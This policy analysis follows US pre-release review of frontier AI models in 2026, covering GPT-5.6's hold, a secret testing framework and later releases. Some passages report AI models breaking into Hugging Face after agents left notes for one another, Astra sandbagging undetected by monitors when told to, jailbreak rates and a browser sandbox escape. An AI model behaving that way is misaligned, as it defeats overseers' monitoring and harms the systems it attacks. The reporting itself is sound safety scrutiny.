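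Secret standards also make unfairness hard to notice. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan warn that an informal system lets officials decide who reaches the market and leaves those they keep out with no legal recourse. There was a concrete reason to worry about this in July, because OpenAI had proposed that the government take a 5% stake in the company, according to reports the week before the launch. Altman told CNBC that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" and that any government shareholding was completely separate from regulation. (Quartz wrote that he confirmed the talks were continuing, but the transcript contains no such confirmation.) He may well be right that the two are separate, but outsiders have to take that on trust if officials can hold up a product without giving reasons while they discuss buying a stake in the company that makes it.

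The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted part of this from the text of the executive order alone. It told clients that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet, and that companies that stay out may then face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. It compared the order with California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, where rules made for one purpose can shape expectations across the whole market. It also noted that the classified criteria would not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, and that a developer might not know in advance whether its model was covered.

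Ropes & Gray was predicting what would happen once many companies had joined a finished scheme, but with GPT-5.6 the expectation came before there was a scheme to join. Three weeks after the signing, OpenAI was already following something close to the scheme's partner stage.

### The replies

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that OpenAI agreed to it and had its own reasons for releasing a strong hacking model in phases. Altman sounded content afterwards, telling CNBC that the government's technical ability had impressed him and that confidence in safety claims was in everyone's interest. Defenders can also argue that if officials can't ask a company to go slowly, they can only do nothing or issue orders, and the Anthropic episode made orders look like a bad option.

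That is a good argument for allowing requests, but it is weaker evidence that this one was free of pressure. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking who said the company was unhappy about the delay. OpenAI had accepted the limit less than two weeks after the Commerce order that took its rival Anthropic's models offline. When Altman offered his praise in July, he expected to bring the same officials another model soon. OpenAI did consent, but its consent under those conditions doesn't show what it would have chosen if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

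The hold was also short, at 13 days. The order's scheme would allow the government up to 30 days before even trusted partners got a model. OpenAI used the time for testing it says it wanted to do anyway.

Critics can answer that the delay was short because officials chose to make it short. Neither OpenAI nor any later developer has a way to insist on 13 days. Still, people who feared in June that the government would hold American models for months were wrong about GPT-5.6, and a regime that usually approves models within two weeks does much less damage than the word "licensing" suggests. How reassuring that is depends on whether approvals stay this fast when officials are busier or like the company less.

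The most persuasive reply concerns the reason for the request. Officials did not claim a general right to inspect software. They were worried about a model that they and OpenAI both considered a match for Mythos at hacking, and the British testers found universal jailbreaks in every round before the launch. Later in July, Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the worry about its hacking was not fanciful. (Restricting sales could not have prevented that, because it happened during OpenAI's own security testing and not through a customer.)

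The administration's case is weaker on the hold's scope and secrecy. A specific danger justifies a measure limited to that danger, but the hold covered even the weakest of the three models, and harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. Nobody has published what officials found, what OpenAI fixed, or why the remaining risk was acceptable on 9 July when it had not been on 26 June. The security concern is a good reason to test the model before release, but it does not explain why officials did not publish the standard for passing. They could have published a general rule and kept the dangerous details secret.

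In the CNBC interview, Altman said government testing is good "as long as the process is understandable, fair, quick". The process was quick for GPT-5.6 by most standards, but nobody outside could understand it, and without criteria or a second comparable case nobody could really judge whether it was fair. Altman also said he wanted people to trust AI the way they trust an aeroplane, without having to wonder whether someone did the safety work. Aviation regulators certify an airliner's design under published rules before it carries paying passengers, which is much closer to formal preclearance than to what OpenAI had just been through.

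## August 2026 onward: the testing framework that was not published

When OpenAI accepted the limited preview in June, it said it would help the administration develop "a repeatable process for future model releases". The White House says it finished such a process on time, but it has kept the text private. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from unnamed people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August or heard about it. A lawsuit later forced the disclosure of the document's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date, 31 July, and its length, seven pages.

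### The 4 August briefing

In the last week of July it was still unclear how the review would work or whether it would really be voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. On Monday 3 August a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

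White House staff went through it with companies the next day. Forlini's sources said those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a source said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. Both accounts could be right, since Axios refers to several meetings that day.

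OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already sent joint feedback on a draft, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House accepted this. Semafor reported on the morning of the briefing that the same companies had not yet seen the details, which may have been true only of the final text.

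It isn't clear what anyone agreed to. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, but Campus Technology points out that the White House announced no agreements and that no participant has described one. No signed agreement under the framework has become public since.

### The reported terms

The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on several unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They also said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan's source agreed.

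The reported definition sounds broader than the executive order, which covers only hacking skill. But the classified threshold may still decide which models count, and the people who spoke to reporters might not have seen it. Without knowing the threshold, a developer whose new model falls between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking skill can't tell from the reported definition whether the model is covered, though the order lets the developer ask.

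The government would have a model for up to 30 days. Under the order, that period ends when trusted partners get the model, while Axios and Nolan describe it as ending at release. None of the accounts quotes the final wording. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing late is more informative, because late training and new safeguards can change what a model will do for a user, but a review at that stage is also most likely to delay the launch.

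During the review, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios's sources added that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a large concession because AI companies use their unreleased models heavily. It might instead mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk, and a company handing over its most valuable product would want to know which officials could access it.

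The reviewers would come from several parts of the administration, and none of the sources named a lead agency. Campus Technology reported that the White House was still deciding what roles NIST and CISA would have.

Outsiders know least about the trusted partners, whom the order lets developers and the government choose together. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear after the briefing who would qualify, or whether a foreign government could. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Foreign eligibility matters particularly to Britain because its AI Security Institute had tested Sol before launch and found the universal jailbreaks. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the questions outsiders could not settle.

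### Leaving out open-weight models

Axios's sources said that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict them after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two sources who said officials told companies at the briefing that they might add open models later. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had staff at the meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seen Trump and Lutnick the week before, but no source says that he asked for the exclusion.

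The framework probably makes little difference to Chinese models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Companies take part to stay in Washington's "good graces", as another source put it, and Chinese laboratories have no such motive. The administration was separately considering export controls and limits on what American companies may host, which would be more relevant.

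The exclusion is harder to defend for American open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for an early look is therefore strongest for open models. The reported disclaimer concerns models already released, so officials could add a review before release without contradicting it.

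Nolan reports that some developers of open models see an advantage in facing fewer obstacles while they catch up. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that Chinese open-source companies might benefit, which the administration presumably does not want.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions, according to Mitchell. Nolan recounts that OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour back to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

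Trump ordered the framework weeks before the break-in, and no named official has publicly given the break-in as a reason for it. Critics did link the two. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the framework's text, cited recent incidents as a reason the public urgently needed it, and Forlini wrote that secrecy might not inspire confidence after such a breach.

The review described in the reported terms is for nearly finished products, so it would not have covered the unreleased model in this incident, a research prototype that got out during OpenAI's own testing. If the rule about employees does apply to developers' staff, it would restrict internal use for at most a month, and only after the company had chosen to submit the model.

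### The argument over secrecy

The administration has said little in public about why it kept the framework private. The White House official who announced its completion told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which doesn't explain the decision. Mitchell's sources said the framework was kept private for national security and because it was still changing.

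National security is a good reason to hide the tests. Campus Technology notes that detailed hacking benchmarks could give attackers a roadmap. The names of trusted partners may also be worth hiding, since hostile states that wanted an unreleased model could use a published list to choose which companies to break into. But these reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The government could tell companies where to send a model, how long the review lasts and how to dispute a finding without revealing anything about hacking.

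The argument that the document is still changing is weaker. Agencies often publish a first version and revise it, as NIST does with its security standards. Companies also had to make decisions under the August version, even if it changed later.

Outside experts with quite different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules on AI, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants weaker rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported that more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked the White House in early September to publish the text.

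The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the preview. On the day of the briefing, Semafor had predicted that companies not briefed by officials would have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had never read.

Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so the secrecy may affect them little. But a small developer can't confirm that it is outside, because the threshold is classified and the definition is vague.

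### What the lawsuit brought out

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved from the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI for the limited preview. It sued the four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

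The government responded quickly with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) shows pictures of the grey pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but the government refused that too on 30 October, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement made in September.

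This time, the refusal came with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. They include the framework itself and a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government offered as its only record on legal authority. That is scant documentation, although officials need little authority to accept a model that a company volunteers.

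The other 28 documents, which matter most for GPT-5.6, are emails to AI laboratories and one letter from the Commerce Department. They identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The first is from 25 June, the day Altman told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, and the last is from 17 September. The government wants to withhold them partly because the names come from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit its launch.

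The index omits the names of the laboratories and models, and some of the June records may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Lutnick opened to approved institutions on 26 June. But the dates and customer lists match what OpenAI described so closely that at least some of the records very probably concern GPT-5.6. If so, officials cleared customers in writing, which is hard to reconcile with the White House official's claim in July that the scope of a release rested "entirely with the companies".

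The phrase "covered model" doesn't prove that the NSA director had made a secret finding about GPT-5.6, because whoever compiled the index in October may have used the later term.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework also seem to conflict with its earlier position. It cited an exemption for properly classified information and warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security", but in August the White House official had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. Part of it may always have been classified, or officials may have classified it later. The government also claimed privileges that protect internal deliberation and presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own request, had argued in August that the agencies had no executive privilege to claim and that final decisions "are textbook public records".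 His argument somewhat weakens the claim about deliberation, since that privilege normally covers advice given before a decision, but it doesn't address the national security claim. There is no known court ruling on either claim.

### Congress

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, asked for a public framework. According to Campus Technology, they wanted to know which agencies would decide that a model was a risk and how a developer could appeal. They argued that unpredictable limits on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, but none has become public.

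Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had raised a related complaint on 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. He wrote to the heads of the two White House offices about reports that somebody had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026)). CAISI completed an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 less than two weeks later and published it, so any such instruction can't have covered all of its assessments. Such an instruction would still help explain why CAISI has published nothing on GPT-5.6.

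The main proposal to replace the arrangement is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, told Fortune that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. By early December the White House had not published the testing framework or announced any amendment, including one to add open models.

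### How the framework compares with the GPT-5.6 process

| | GPT-5.6, June and July | The August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request from two White House offices, which thought the model matched Mythos at hacking | A developer volunteers a closed model that is state-of-the-art and a national security risk, with neither term defined (unnamed sources) |
| Tester | CAISI (one unnamed source) | Officials from several parts of the administration (unnamed sources) |
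| Time limit | None announced; the preview lasted 13 days | Up to 30 days (the order and unnamed sources) |
| Choice of customers | OpenAI proposed about 20, and officials responded | Written procedure unknown; officials cleared names from customer lists (the government's index) |
| Public record | OpenAI's announcements and safety reports, but no CAISI results | A title, a date and a page count |

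The time limit is the clearest gain for developers. A company that submits a model now can at least point to a 30-day maximum, though that is more than twice as long as the GPT-5.6 preview. The reports don't cover what happens if testers are still worried on the last day.

The trigger has changed less than the table suggests. OpenAI's cooperation was also legally voluntary, and none of the reported terms would stop officials from approaching a company that had not come forward.

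Semafor's sources had expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and the records on customers suggest that it did. Nearly seven weeks after the framework was completed, officials were still writing to laboratories to say which partners the government had cleared, which was the practice Altman had objected to in June.

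## July to December 2026: how later frontier models were released

In July, Altman told CNBC that he expected OpenAI's next model to go more smoothly in Washington. That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. Its release is the best available test of whether the hold on GPT-5.6 set a precedent, because Astra came from the same company, was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and came out after the White House had finished its framework.

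Federal testing and early access for chosen defenders were both familiar before June, but it was new for officials to have a say in which customers could use a general commercial product.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI slowed Astra down over the summer for two reasons. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Astra had played no part in it, but OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company used the time to isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and tighten its standards for the models' behaviour. OpenAI then concluded that Astra's hacking skill might reach Critical, the top rating in its Preparedness Framework, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it built stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026),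 published on 10 August, suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

OpenAI did not attribute either step to a government request. Its own framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when the company uses it only internally. The delay seems to have been longer than the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview. OpenAI described the delay as "several weeks", and 24 days passed between the Axios report and the launch.

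It is less clear how much the pause in training achieved. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a later OpenAI statement that it had been training a new internal model since that date, and that the model was already beating everything else on its benchmarks. By his reckoning, OpenAI set 10,000 copies of the model to work on a famous mathematical problem four days into its training and had a solution four days later. He wrote that if that was all it took to get a generation ahead of Astra, these pauses "are not going to end up meaning very much".

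OpenAI said the pause was meant to secure its training systems, and two weeks may have been enough for some of that work, though the pause looks weak as a way of buying time. His example also shows how much happens before any release. Those 10,000 agents were working inside OpenAI, where limits on which customers can use a finished product have no effect.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one step below Astra, partly because Sol never completed a working attack on a well-defended browser. Astra completed such an attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

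After 29 hours, Astra had escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and could run its own code. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. This took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system.

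Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the test on which Sol had roughly matched Mythos, is weaker evidence. The benchmark uses old flaws, and OpenAI warned that Astra might have memorized some of them from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and found two unreported flaws in the process.

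Irregular's results look less alarming than OpenAI's, which may be because its targets and test conditions were different. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and its own experts' tests describe complete attacks on two. So the company seems to have applied the definition cautiously. That was sensible, because rating the model too high would mostly cost some delay, while rating it too low could have put a tool for breaking into browsers on general sale. (It rated Astra High for biological and chemical risk and below High for AI self-improvement.)

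### What customers could use, and when

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to "a limited set of organizations", according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Paying ChatGPT users, API customers and Amazon cloud customers were to get it "over the coming days". The first organisations belonged to Daybreak, the newer name for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch frustrated users and that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon.

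OpenAI's launch post did not set a date for general availability, and the exact day is not known. The wider release had probably happened by 29 September, by which time OpenAI had added a section to the system card about Dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra.

OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced hacking help, regardless of the date. Only a small group of alpha testers could use it at first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through a more permissive tier called Daybreak Blue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that both the first Daybreak version and the one planned for subscribers blocked those capabilities.

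In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its normal safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With the Daybreak Blue tier, it completed 92%. For red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue users still got full answers to only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

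This restriction was much narrower than June's, which had covered harmless as well as dangerous uses. A company outside Daybreak would wait a few days to use Astra for ordinary purposes and would need to prove its identity only to get help with exploits.

This approach works only if the safeguards hold. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol, although OpenAI had built those tests from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and says it addressed them. Mowshowitz still expects a determined attacker to get past the model's refusals, and thinks the real protection is the monitoring around the model.

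The early stage probably did little for defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes its purpose as letting businesses address vulnerabilities, but the first organisations to get access had the full safeguards switched on and were promised a lead of only days. Daybreak Blue would give defenders a longer-lasting advantage.

The cheaper models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. Both were rated High, and OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 rather than those it had built for Astra. In June, by contrast, the cheapest model had been held back along with the flagship.

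### The federal review of Astra

The Trump administration reviewed Astra before its release. Altman confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it," and called it a "productive process". The interview took place around a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just interviewed him in front of the delegates. That setting may have discouraged Altman from criticizing the Commerce Department, but he had no obvious reason to invent a review.

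Constantin reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the government had asked for no changes. Mowshowitz quotes Brockman calling the review the "standard testing process together with the government". Eight weeks earlier, in July, Altman had said OpenAI was going through the process for the first time.

Neither man is quoted as naming the agency that did the review, so "a review by the administration" is a safer description than "a White House review". CAISI is the most likely tester because it had tested GPT-5.6 and had a standing agreement with OpenAI, but this is an inference.

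It is also uncertain whether officials followed the August framework. The executive order allowed them to have the model for up to 30 days before the first partners got it. To use all 30 days before 3 September, they would have needed Astra by 4 August, the day White House staff took companies through the framework. That is possible, though a shorter review would fit the dates better. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* says Altman was due to brief Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on OpenAI's "latest advanced model" shortly before the 1 August deadline, but it does not name the model.

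The result differs from July, when Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials. OpenAI may have learned what the testers look for and fixed those problems in advance. It had also spent August on its own safeguards. Or the review may have been shallow. Mowshowitz believes the government's testers do not understand what is going on and react "basically on vibes". He offers no inside evidence for that, and CAISI's staff were not beginners. But nobody has published what they tested, so Brockman's remark is not proof that they tested it well.

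"Nothing to change" may also refer only to the cyber safeguards, since the executive order concerns hacking skill. One of the most worrying findings in OpenAI's system card is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because its written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing. In tests where OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly without the monitors noticing. Officials could have been satisfied with the cyber safeguards without ever examining this problem.

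The British institute, AISI, also tested Astra, and OpenAI published a summary. In one set of tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research of its own accord. In another, AISI was unsure whether Astra attacked forbidden targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were simulated. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on that question when OpenAI released the model. The European Union had no equivalent chance to test Astra before its release because, as Constantin notes, the European Commission's evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market.

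There is no sign that officials asked OpenAI to limit access to Astra. OpenAI had cited the government's request when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview. In *Path to Astra*, it justified the delay and the locked features by citing its own Preparedness Framework and did not mention the government. OpenAI had disclosed the earlier request and complained about it, so it would probably have disclosed another. But it also wanted to stay on good terms with the same officials and may have kept quiet for that reason.

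Astra's release followed the sequence in the executive order more closely than GPT-5.6's had. The government examined the model first, then organisations with security work got access, and then the public did. With GPT-5.6, federal testing had continued after the first customers started using the model.

### Grok, Gemini, Claude and GPT-6.2

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in the same week that GPT-5.6 came out. In May, NIST had announced agreements with xAI and Google DeepMind that allow federal testing of their models. It is therefore plausible that the government tested Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 4 models, but the agreements alone don't show that it did.

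Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, on 28 October, when only selected users had access. The restriction alone is little evidence of safety concerns or US government involvement, because companies also limit early versions when they are short of computing power or the product is unfinished.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Four consecutive 30-day reviews would take about four months, so if Google submitted all four models, the reviews must have overlapped or been much shorter than the 30-day maximum. Google may instead have submitted only some of them, since the framework covers only models above a threshold.

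Anthropic continued its June pattern of pairing a public model with a restricted one. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, along with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to selected organisations (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and introduced Mythos 5.2 with it.

Anthropic also had to keep the promise of early government testing it had made to get the export controls lifted. If that promise covered Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, early testing of those models was barely voluntary for Anthropic.

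OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November, with a cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

In the table, "not known" leaves a question open. It does not mean that no test or request took place.

| Model | Date (2026) | Developer's own risk rating | Days of restricted access | Who asked for the restriction | Government's role on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Preview 26 June, general release 9 July | High for cyber and biology | 13 | Two White House offices | Tests by CAISI (one unnamed source); officials responded to OpenAI's customer list |
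| Grok 4.5 | Week of 9 July | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known; xAI had a testing agreement with CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | First organisations 3 September | Critical for cyber, High for biology | Not known; OpenAI promised wider access within days | OpenAI's own decision, by its account | Review before release, with no changes requested (OpenAI's executives) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users by 28 October | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known; Google DeepMind had a testing agreement with CAISI |
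| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 on 9 November | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known; Anthropic had promised early access for some models |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known; Google DeepMind had a testing agreement with CAISI |

### Anthropic's pause in November

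On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Leading AI companies had already signed a joint letter on "pacing" in August, after the summer's security incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

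For a customer who wants the newest model, a company's pause feels much the same as a government's hold, but the company can end its own pause. Anthropic can resume general releases whenever it decides its filters are good enough, while OpenAI would have had to defy two White House offices to end the GPT-5.6 preview early. Anthropic also gave its reasons under its chief executive's name, whereas the officials behind the June request never gave reasons under their own names.

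The company's version has weaknesses too. Outsiders cannot check whether it has met the standard of "until the filters improve", just as they could not check CAISI's unpublished standard. One company's pause also does not bind its competitors, and their continued sales give the company a strong reason to decide that its filters are ready.

Anthropic also had possible government action to consider when it chose the November pause. The Commerce Department could still bring back the export controls, and better filters would make that less likely. The June controls had made weak filters much riskier for Anthropic than before, though this doesn't mean that anyone in Washington asked for the pause.

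### Which parts of June came back

OpenAI again submitted a model for testing before release with Astra, and officials looked at it. OpenAI had agreed to such tests in 2024, so the practice did not start with GPT-5.6. But the tests seem to have become less optional in practice. Altman's "of course" suggests that by September he did not seriously consider launching a model like Astra without a federal review. The evidence for other companies is thinner, because only OpenAI's account of Astra shows a later model going through such a review.

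Companies also used staged access again, and more of them did so. OpenAI used it for Astra, Anthropic for Mythos 5.1, and Google, whatever its reason, for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, points out that all three run programmes giving vetted defenders special access. It concludes that what businesses can buy off the shelf is deliberately a step behind what the laboratories know their models can do. The companies developed this practice themselves, beginning with Mythos, and would very likely have continued it even if the White House had not called OpenAI in June. The government's request may have made it more respectable.

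The main change in June was that the government chose the customers, and nothing public shows that it did so for Astra. The first users came from OpenAI's own programme, which had its own identity checks. Officials also had less reason to review a list of names because OpenAI had locked the most dangerous features for almost everyone.

But the practice continued after GPT-5.6. The last of the government's withheld messages to AI laboratories about cleared partners is dated 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale and two weeks after Astra reached its first customers. It could concern more advanced access to Astra, the cheaper GPT-6 models that came out five days later, or another company's product. In each case, officials were still clearing names for an unreleased model that month, which makes OpenAI's silence about any such list for Astra weaker evidence that none existed.
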